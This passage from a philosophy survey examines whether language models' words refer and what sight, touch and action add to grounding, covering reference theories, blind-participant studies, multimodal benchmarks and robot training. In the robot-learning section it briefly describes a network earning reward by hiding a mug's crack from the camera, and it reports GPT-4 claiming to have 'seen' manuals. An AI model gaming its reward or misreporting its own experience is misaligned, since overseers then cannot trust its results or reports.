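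The philosopher Jessica Pepp also defends *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025). In a talk, *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, she distinguishes two sources of meaning. On "subjectivist" semantics, words get their meaning from the beliefs and intentions of the person who produces them. On "consumerist" semantics, they get it from the language in use, whatever the user believes or intends. Pepp thinks human language draws on both sources and a model's language only on the second. The woman with the jug is an example of how the two can differ, because what she has in mind is not what "mug" refers to in English.

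The ants' tracks also look like English, so what makes a model's output English? Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, proposes that sensitivity to grammar is enough. On this view, if someone says a Swahili sentence without understanding it but treats its first word as a noun and its second as a verb, the words keep their Swahili meanings. Dust that settles into the same shapes is not sensitive to grammar, so it contains no words. Koch replies that producing words of a language also requires intending them as words of that language, because a cough that happens to sound like "go" isn't the word "go". But the cough is a weak example against Green, because grammar had no influence on it, whereas grammar had a great deal of influence on the model's output.

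### What the designers wanted

Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, agrees with Koch that a model's names can refer but denies that they do so through chains of communication. Wheeler argues that training uses internet posts as data about word sequences, much as someone could count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what the books argue. On Wheeler's account, the names refer because the designers meant to build a system that gives true and relevant answers, and they succeeded.

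He gives the example of a bank that sends automatic emails to him and his son, who are both called Samuel and share an email account. No employee has either man in mind when an email goes out, but the "Samuel" in each email refers to one of them because the bank and its customers set up the arrangement for that purpose. Similarly, a thermostat has no intentions, but it displays a truth when it shows the temperature because its makers designed it to.

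These examples show that intentions can be general and remote, but they don't rule out chains. "Samuel" refers to Wheeler in an email because he wrote his name on a form and the bank's computer passed it on, which looks like a chain. Part of his evidence about training is also poor, because it comes from asking ChatGPT how it works. A chatbot's answer to that question mostly repeats published descriptions, as ChatGPT's own output stated.

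Lederman and Mahowald raise a different problem for views of this kind. One team might build a model to measure how probable sentences are, while another builds the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if the word "mug" referred only in the second team's copy. A defender could accept this result, since what the coin-checker's states represent also depends on its owner's purposes, but then the word's reference is derived in the sense that worried critics of machine meaning.

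### Whether readers lend the meaning

In an earlier article, "Meaning by courtesy", Ostertag called the content of such texts an illusion. Hattiangadi and Schoubye develop the idea that readers supply this content. Suppose an ant's trail resembles the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window". A reader may pretend that a competent speaker wrote it and take it to mean that a flying mammal is stuck there. They call this "ersatz" meaning and think that a chatbot's output has only this kind. The output can still teach people things, because readers choose the interpretation most likely to be relevant and true.

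Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept an awkward consequence of this view. If a chatbot writes that a bat is a mammal and can fly, a reader who takes "bat" to mean a baseball bat has not, strictly speaking, misunderstood. Similarly, a reader who took "mugs break when dropped" to be about gullible people would have made an unhelpful choice but not an error. Most of us would say that the reader had misread the sentence, just as we would if the reader had found it on a leaflet of unknown origin.

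Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, point out another cost. If a false sentence in a machine-written biography is false only under an interpretation that readers give it, people who want to check machine text for truth have nothing definite to check. But Baggio and Murphy also reject externalism. They are internalists, who hold that words are instructions to a mind and that people refer while words do not. They raise several objections to Mandelkern and Linzen:

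- Histories of use suit names and words like "water", but it is unclear what "democracy" would trace back to. "Here" and "us" need a speaker with a place in space and society, which a model lacks.
- A model handles tokens, and a token that is only a fragment of a word has no history of referring to anything.
- A model trained only on ant trails that accidentally spelled English sentences would tell us nothing about reference, however fluent it became.

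The first objection limits externalism but doesn't refute it for "mug", because that word's history includes mugs. The second is no stronger than Ruyant's similar point about tokens. The third is consistent with externalism, since an externalist would also say that words learned from ant trails don't refer, because the trails have no history of referential use.

Baggio and Murphy end with a compromise. A machine's text can have electrons as its subject matter without the machine referring to them. This comes close to what Mandelkern and Linzen want for "mugs break when dropped", since the sentence is about mugs and people can check it against mugs. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether words can refer at all, and it applies equally to the words in a cookery book.

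### Libraries, photocopiers and new names

If a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to Shakespeare. No one intended to make the copy, but somebody had used the name on the original page. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) call this derivative reference in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* and use it to develop a view associated with the psychologist Alison Gopnik, that a language model is a "cultural technology" like a library, which passes on what people have written but has no thoughts of its own.

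Models also write new sentences, an obvious objection that Lederman and Mahowald answer with two simpler programs. The first picks single words at random from a collection of texts and copies them. Each word refers, but if the words happen to form "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole means nothing because it arose by chance. The second program takes that sentence and replaces the name, giving "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This new sentence is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the sentence's structure. A language model does something similar on a much larger scale. It produces intelligible text when given intelligible text, and would presumably produce gibberish if given gibberish.

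Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that models aren't sensitive to intelligibility, citing a version of the permutation objection that the same strings would have produced the same network even if they had meant something else. But a photocopier would also have produced the same page if the words on the original had meant something else, and the words on the copy would then have had those other meanings. A copy takes its reference from the original whether or not the machine could detect a change in meaning.

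Names that the model invents are a more serious problem for the library view. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, joined the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but presumably no one had ever used it for him, so the model had no earlier use to copy.

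They consider four groups of people whose intentions might supply the reference:

- **Trainers who gave feedback.** But a model without that training could probably do the task too.
- **The model's creators.** But this leads to the two teams with the same model and different purposes.
- **The user who wrote the prompt.** But the same prompt could come from a random generator, and they think the name would still refer.
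- **The reader.** This is the best option in their view, but it makes it hard to explain why words that the wind writes in sand don't refer.

They suggest the simplest explanation is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. Interpretationists ascribe whatever mental states best explain behaviour, so for them this is evidence that the model has intentions. On this view, the model uses words with intentions of its own, as a librarian does, and doesn't just store other people's words like a library.

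The evidence is suggestive but thin, since it comes from a single reply. The model may have written a plausible revolutionary's life one phrase at a time, and readers then found the person who fitted it best. To find out whether the model had settled on Robespierre before writing the clues, researchers could look for a representation of him in its internal states before the first clue, then change those states to see whether the clues change too.

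### Three sentences about mugs

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot about a chipped blue mug on her desk and asks it to name the mug. The chatbot suggests "Tidemark". The table applies the accounts to three sentences the chatbot might then produce.

| What reference depends on | "Mugs break when dropped" | "The mug on your desk will break" | "Tidemark will break" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A history of use (Mandelkern and Linzen) | "Mugs" refers to mugs | History supplies the kind of thing, and her message supplies which one | The name has no earlier history |
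| A design that preserves use (Koch) | Refers | Refers if it continues her use | Someone must first fix the reference, and the design only preserves it |
| The language in use (Pepp) | Refers | English leaves open which mug | English has no such name |
| The producer's intentions (Hattiangadi and Schoubye) | Readers lend the meaning | Readers lend the meaning | Readers lend the meaning |
| The designers' intentions (Wheeler) | Refers | Refers if the system uses her message as intended | Refers if naming things is part of its purpose |
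| People, not words (Baggio and Murphy) | About mugs, without referring | She can use it to refer to her mug | She can refer with the name, but the chatbot can't |
| Copying from people (Lederman and Mahowald) | Refers derivatively | Refers derivatively, through her message | Nothing to copy, so perhaps the chatbot has an intention |

The second sentence depends heavily on the woman's message. Without it, the sentence would be like the same words printed in a fortune cookie. "Your desk" would mean the desk of whoever opened the cookie, so the sentence would be about a different mug for each reader, or none.

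"Tidemark" is easier to explain than "Marion Starlight", because the woman has already picked out the mug and asked for a name. Once she accepts the suggestion, it names the mug just as a word she picked at random from a dictionary would. The accounts differ on whether it refers to the mug before she reads it. Koch's chains can start from a description, and "the chipped blue mug on your desk" is a suitable one because its words already refer. But a description fixes what a name refers to only if someone uses it for that purpose, and Koch's argument doesn't explain how a system without intentions could do so.

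### Why inherited reference comes cheaply

If a model can inherit reference, as some accounts hold, then "mugs" in the first sentence refers to mugs whether the pattern system or the model system produced it. Both systems learned the word from the same people, and their makers may have had the same aims. Even the program that copies single words at random, which can't predict anything, prints a "mug" that refers to mugs. So the fact that a system's word refers is no evidence that the system represents a mug, let alone what happens when one falls.

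Reference doesn't require being right, either. Luke's one substantial belief about Peano is false, yet he still refers to Peano. If a chatbot wrote that china mugs float to the floor, it would be wrong about mugs, which is possible only if its words were about mugs.

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that models may inherit reference but argues that this doesn't explain their behaviour. Tracing a word in the output back through the training data to a city doesn't show how a model keeps Paris in France apart from Paris in Texas. To explain that, we have to look at how training turned people's uses of the words into relations among the network's numbers.

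A coined name is more useful here than an existing word because the training data contains no record of what happens to Tidemark. Suppose the woman later writes that the blue one fell into the sink and lost its handle, and then asks whether she can still pick up Tidemark by the handle. To answer reliably across many such conversations, the system has to connect the name with the mug she described and track its condition.

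## What sight, touch and action add

A chatbot that has only a woman's messages about Tidemark can't look at the mug to see whether the handle has come off. Researchers can measure how much a system loses by lacking a sense by comparing people who have the sense with people who don't, and language models trained on pictures with models trained only on text.

### What people blind from birth know about appearance

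The philosopher John Locke argued that a blind person could learn to call marigolds yellow but might think that "yellow" meant a texture. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested how much people blind from birth know about how animals look. Twenty blind and 20 sighted people sorted cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by similarity of shape, skin texture or colour. For each pair of animals, the researchers calculated how often each group put them in the same pile, then correlated the two groups' results. A correlation of 1 would mean identical sorting.

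| Sorted by | Blind group with sighted group | Average sighted person with sighted group | Average blind person with sighted group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.12 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is, rather than remembering what sighted people tell them. If they relied on memory, they should know most about the features that are easiest to describe. But blind and sighted participants agreed least about colour, which was by far the easiest feature for sighted people to label consistently. Inference works well for a bat, which is a mammal, so it probably has fur, and flies, so it is probably shaped like a bird. It works less well for exceptions. Only the sighted participants put the elephant, rhino, hippo and pig in a separate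 texture pile. It works badly for colour, because related animals often differ in colour.

Blind people can also reason about colour when an object has its colour for a reason. In a study that the National Eye Institute (2021) describes, they understood that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various objects would have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. Both groups estimated more colours for objects whose colours serve a purpose. One blind participant explained that colours grab a child's attention. The estimates correlated with separate ratings of how useful many colours would be, at 0.82 for blind participants and 0.84 for sighted participants.

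Arbitrary facts are harder to work out. Hauptman and colleagues report that in earlier research only half of the blind participants called bananas yellow and polar bears white, whereas all the sighted ones did. Language models tend to get such facts right because they are trained on so much text. GPT-4 even gives the right colour for an axolotl (pink).

GPT-4 also answered the questions about fairy tale books and manuals. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.5 with those of individuals in each group. On the differences within pairs, it agreed with the blind group (0.60) but not reliably with the sighted group (0.23). This might mean that GPT-4 reasons about purposes as blind people do, but Hauptman and colleagues allow that it could be drawing on its much larger memory of text. Its explanations don't help to decide between these, since it justified one answer by referring to the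 manuals "I've seen" when it had never seen any.

A blind person is also very different from a text-only model, because she can touch, hear and move. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* reports that blind people produced fewer gestures than sighted people for animals and for objects they can't handle, but not for objects they can handle. A mug is an object they can handle, so someone who has never seen one may still know its weight, its warmth and the sound it makes on tiles. The studies of blind people therefore show that people can learn a good deal about appearance without sight, but they can't show that a system with no senses would learn the same things. Text could still support the kind of inference these studies describe, which starts from what a thing is and what it is for.

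### Comparing models with human ratings

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared four language models' ratings of about 4,442 words with existing human ratings on 18 scales. Seven scales measured non-sensorimotor features, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six measured how much people experience the thing through a particular sense, and five how much they experience it through actions of a particular part of the body, such as the hand or the torso. The models received the same instructions as the people.

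The researchers asked whether a model's ratings were as close to one person's as two people's ratings are to each other. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model's ratings were further from a person's than another person's were.

| Model | Training, as Xu and colleagues describe it | Non-sensorimotor (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Actions (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
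| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

To estimate the effect of images, the researchers compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and Gemini with PaLM. The newer models improved most on scales that correlate with vision in people's ratings, including touch and how easily people can picture something. A scale's correlation with vision explained 70% of the variation in improvement for the OpenAI models and 26% for Google's.

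This is suggestive, but training on pictures isn't the only difference between the newer models and the older ones. It is also unclear which models count as text-only. Hauptman and colleagues describe the version of GPT-4 they used as trained exclusively on text, while Xu and colleagues treat GPT-4 as a model trained on images. A model that accepts only text may still have been trained on pictures, and outsiders know too little about GPT-4's training to be sure whether it was.

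The ratings also measure more than knowledge of objects. A rating of how much people experience a flower by smelling it is about human experience as well as flowers. A system could predict correctly what happens to a falling mug and still be bad at rating how much people use their torsos with mugs. Giving a number is also a separate skill, since MPT-7B failed to rate sentences that its probabilities could tell apart. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites evidence that training a model further on some of the human ratings can substantially improve the rest of its sensorimotor judgements. If training on ratings can close part of the gap, a missing sense may not be its only cause.

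In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) take the results as evidence that language alone gives an impoverished picture of things we know through our bodies. They also ask how much sensory experience is already present in language. The more there is, the harder it is to separate the contributions of language and the senses by comparing text with images.

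### The same model with and without pictures

A cleaner comparison is between a text-only model and a copy of it that has also been trained on pictures. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, compared several published pairs of this kind. They wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions that people can answer by imagining a situation, such as whether the elbows are higher than the hips when someone stands with their hands behind their back. Other questions concerned the hardness, sound, taste or smell of things.

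| Text-only model | Score | Model trained further on pictures | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 38.3% | LLaVA1.6-Vicuna-7B | 41.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.0% | LLaVA1.6-Mistral-7B | 45.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 49.4% | Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct | 51.0% |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 62.3% | Qwen2-VL-72B-Instruct | 63.9% |

The average gain was 2.3 percentage points. People scored 86%, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69%. The models did worst on the visual questions, especially those that required mentally turning or folding a shape. The largest Qwen model with picture training got 54% of the visual questions right and 88% of the others, while people did about equally well on both.

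Yang and colleagues suggest that captioned pictures teach a model what things look like at one moment, but seldom what happens when they move. A photograph of a mug on a table, for example, doesn't show how the mug falls. This would explain why training on pictures adds so little here. Further training on the benchmark's own written questions raised GPT-4o-Mini's score from 58% to 79%, so text could supply some of what the pictures hadn't. But similar training made no significant difference to the Qwen2 models.

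The results of a second test were more favorable to picture training. It checked whether a model's vector for a word like "small" is closer to its vector for "little" than to its vector for "big". CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, got 75% of the visual words right, more than any other model tested. The text-only BERT got 70%, but VisualBERT, a version with picture training, got only 66%. How a model learns from pictures therefore seems to matter more than whether it learns from them at all.

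All these models date from 2024 or earlier. The questions came without images, so they measure what the models had learned from training on pictures, not the separate advantage of being able to look at a mug while answering.

### How a word becomes linked to a scene

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, tracked how links between scenes and words develop during training. They used transcripts of conversations with young children that included transcribers' notes on what was happening, such as a child taking a book from her mother. They gave every word two unrelated tokens, one for its use in the notes and one for its use in speech. Nothing in the input linked the two "book" tokens, so a network could learn the connection only from how people talk in different situations.

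After training small networks from scratch, they gave them new scene notes followed by an unfinished remark such as "I love this". They tested 100 nouns, and measured the surprisal of the spoken word after a matching note and after notes that mentioned something else. The gain from grounding is the average difference:

gain = surprisal after a mismatched note − surprisal after the matching note.

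In transformers, the type of network behind most language models, the gain grew throughout training. At first it was larger for words whose two tokens often occurred close together, but this connection later weakened, so co-occurrence alone doesn't explain the whole gain. An older type of network, the LSTM, learned the co-occurrences but hardly used the notes to predict words.

The researchers also found attention heads that carry information from the object in the scene to the place where the network predicts the object's name, and the predictions depended on these heads. After 20,000 training steps, the right word had an average surprisal of 4.77. Switching off these heads raised it to 5.62, while switching off the same number of random heads barely changed it (4.76). In natural logarithms, the rise to 5.62 means the word's typical probability fell by more than half.

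But a scene note is still text, written by someone who watched the child. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the study can be seen as studying how symbols become connected to one another, so they repeated it with photographs, using an image network that had never learned from captions. The gain was smaller, but switching off the corresponding heads again did more harm than switching off random ones.

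The photographs make this good evidence for sensory grounding, because something in the network links the word to part of an image. How the image is connected to an actual book is a separate question, as it is for any photograph.

### Expecting a hidden ball to reappear

Unlike a photograph, video shows how things change. In violation-of-expectation experiments, psychologists show infants a possible event and an impossible one, such as a ball that vanishes behind a screen. If an infant looks longer at the impossible event, this suggests that the infant expected something else.

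*GRASP* (Jassim, Holubar and colleagues, 2023) turned these experiments into questions for language models that accept video. It simulated 16 kinds of scene covering eight principles, including that objects fall without support and continue to exist when hidden. Each kind had 128 plausible videos and 128 implausible ones, and the model had to say whether the event was plausible. All the models scored at or below the 50% expected from guessing, while people averaged about 80%. But the models also had trouble describing simple scenes, so some of their failures may have come from misperceiving the videos rather than from ignorance of physics. The models tested are now several generations old.

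A model that predicts video can take the test without using language. V-JEPA learns to predict its own internal representation of the next part of a video, rather than every pixel. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) measures the model's "surprise", the gap between its prediction and what follows, on pairs of videos that match except that one contains an impossible event. Higher surprise at the impossible video counts as understanding the physical principle it breaks.

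Two later papers give reasons for caution about that measure. In *IntPhys 2* (2025), a ball passes behind a screen, and in the impossible version it fails to reappear as it should. V-JEPA's surprise was no higher for the impossible video. The paper suggests that looking back almost 200 frames was too difficult for the model, even though its input still included the ball. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) found that surprise rose and fell similarly in possible and impossible videos. A small random difference in average surprise could therefore decide which video counts as more surprising, and so whether the model passes.

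Newer models also learn from actions. *LeWorldModel* (2026) tested one in three simulated environments by making objects jump to a random place, and the model's surprise was higher than in undisturbed scenes. *Two Actions from One State* (November 2026) compared that model with another, Fork-JEPA, using two kinds of disturbance. In one, the object that the actions control jumped in a way that no action could have caused. In the other, part of the scene changed colour. The table shows each model's surprise at the jump divided by its surprise at the colour change.

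| Simulated task | LeWorldModel | Fork-JEPA |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 1.3 | 7.5 |
| PushT | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Cube | 1.9 | 3.0 |

A ratio near 1 would mean that the model doesn't distinguish an impossible movement from any other change in the picture. Fork-JEPA distinguishes them much better, at least in TwoRoom.

### Objects or patterns in pixels

A video predictor could also be a pattern system. It could learn that a patch of colour usually stays near where it was a moment ago, without representing the patch as an object. Its prediction error would still be high when the patch jumped across the screen, so a high error is weak evidence that the predictor has a model of objects.

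The comparison between Fork-JEPA and LeWorldModel is a little stronger because both received the same events, so the number of pixels that changed can't explain why their ratios were 7.5 and 1.3. But Fork-JEPA might just give less weight to colour. In PushT, the two disturbances also affected different things, since the colour change was to the goal area and the jump was by the controlled object.

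Hidden objects are a better test. Once a mug has rolled behind a box, no pixels show where it is, so a system that expects it on the other side has to keep some record of it. V-JEPA's failure after a long delay suggests that any such record didn't last. Even a success wouldn't show what the system had recorded. If the mug broke behind the box, a predictor with a model of mugs should expect pieces, while one that only continues movements should expect the whole mug to roll out.

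Researchers could probe and edit the video model's internal state, as they have done with language models, to test whether changing the hidden mug's recorded position makes the model predict that the mug will emerge somewhere else. The surprise scores alone don't show whether it would.

### Training a robot on success

A robot model takes in camera images and often a typed instruction, and it outputs movements. Such a model strengthens the case for content only if mugs affect which movements count as successful during training, which depends on how the model learns.

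In imitation learning, the network learns to output the movement that a human operator made next. Training scores its output against the recording, just as pre-training scores a language model's prediction against the actual next word. If the operator fumbled and dropped the mug, a network that copies the fumble exactly gets a perfect score.

In reinforcement learning, the network tries out movements and gets a reward when the task succeeds, for example when the mug reaches the shelf in one piece. If the mug breaks, the network gets no reward, whatever anyone has written or believes about mugs. This avoids the objection that post-training only makes a language model agree with its judges. If training preserves a state in the network because it helps keep mugs whole, teleosemantic theories give us good reason to say that the state is about mugs. That reason doesn't depend on any writer or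 reader, though someone still had to decide what to reward.

The reward depends on detecting whether the mug is whole. If a camera does this, a network can also earn the reward by turning the broken side away from the lens. Its state might then have the function of making mugs look whole. Many robots also practise in simulators, where a program determines what breaks, as it did for PIGLeT, so the mugs that shape their training are simulated.

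A robot's internal states could also represent very little about mugs. A state that makes the gripper close gently around a mug might represent little more than "squeeze this less". If every practice drop ended the trial immediately, training would not reward the network for distinguishing tiles from a mattress. The robot's states could then be about mugs in a stronger sense than a chatbot's, but contain less information about what happens to mugs.

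### Finding out that one mug has changed

Reynolds's distinction between having content and being able to repair new errors applies to robots too. If someone covers a robot's camera and then knocks the handle off Tidemark, the robot can't find out, even if its states are about mugs.

Reynolds calls the missing ability corrective control. It belongs to what Reynolds terms an arrangement, meaning a model together with the records, tools, sensors and human reviewers in use for a particular task. Corrective control takes five features, here applied to a robot that checks whether Tidemark is cracked before pouring coffee into it:

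1. **Target access.** The crack has to affect something that reaches the arrangement. A crack underneath the mug has no effect on a camera above it.
2. **Detectability.** The arrangement must be able to register that the picture conflicts with its record of the mug as sound.
3. **Independence.** The check must not simply repeat the original error. Asking the same model whether it is sure may only produce the same mistake again.
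4. **Attribution.** The conflict must be specific enough to act on. "Something is wrong in the kitchen" won't save the coffee.
5. **Uptake.** The result must change what the arrangement does, and in time.

All five features have to work together along one path. Reynolds's example is a thermometer with a separate monitor that correctly raises an alarm whenever the readings drift. If people ignore every alarm, the first four features are present but the error remains.

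A system can't determine from general knowledge alone whether a particular mug has cracked. If 40% of the mugs that fall into a certain sink crack, and a text-only system knows only this, its best guess about each fallen mug is "not cracked", which will be right 60% of the time. Reading more about mugs in general can't improve that score.

Now add a camera whose pictures give the right answer for 95% of both cracked and sound mugs. If a mug looks cracked, the probability that it really is rises from 40% to

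(0.4 × 0.95) / (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05) = 0.38 / 0.41, or about 93%.

If the mug looks sound, the probability that it is cracked falls to about 3%. The camera misses 5% of cracked mugs, and a second check that makes the same mistakes, such as another picture from the same angle, would miss those mugs too. The robot could instead tap the mug and listen. If that test also misses 5% of cracked mugs, independently of the camera, only 0.25% of cracked mugs (0.05 × 0.05) will pass both.

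The routes to information about a particular mug have different weaknesses:

| Route | What it can supply about Tidemark | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Training on text alone | What usually happens to mugs like it | Nothing that happened after training can reach it |
| The woman's message | Her report of its condition | If she is wrong, nothing in the message reveals it |
| Retrieval from records | Its size, its maker, an old photograph | The record may predate the damage or concern another mug |
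| Camera | How it looks now, from one side | It may miss a hairline crack |
| Measuring tool | Its weight, or whether it leaks | The system may choose the wrong tool or ignore the reading |
| Robot arm | What happens when the robot lifts or fills it | The test may break it |

Training on pictures isn't listed as a separate route because it also ends before the woman buys the mug. Reynolds distinguishes between what a model gets from such training and what a camera supplies while the model is working. Yang and colleagues found that pictures seen in training added little to the models' answers about how bodies and shapes move. Given Reynolds's distinction, we can infer almost nothing from this about how useful a camera would be for checking Tidemark's handle.

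A system with a camera still needs general knowledge. A picture can show a thin dark line on the side of a mug, but not that cracked china may leak or break when someone pours in boiling water. Training on text could supply that knowledge, and a single current picture might then be enough to apply it to that mug.

Reynolds' account predicts that access to records will mainly help with questions that records can answer, such as how much Tidemark holds according to its maker, and that a camera will mainly help with questions about Tidemark's present condition. If records alone helped equally with both, that would be evidence against the distinction between the routes. Reynolds accepts that a simpler theory, on which each route just supplies different information, makes the same prediction. To support Reynolds' account over that theory, the five features would have to predict new cases better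 than it does, and so far Reynolds has tried out the comparison only on simulated data.

A correction may also not last beyond the conversation. If the woman tells a chatbot that Tidemark has lost its handle, the chatbot can take this into account for the rest of the conversation. But its parameters don't change, so in the next conversation it may suggest picking the mug up by the handle, unless the system has saved the correction and loads it.
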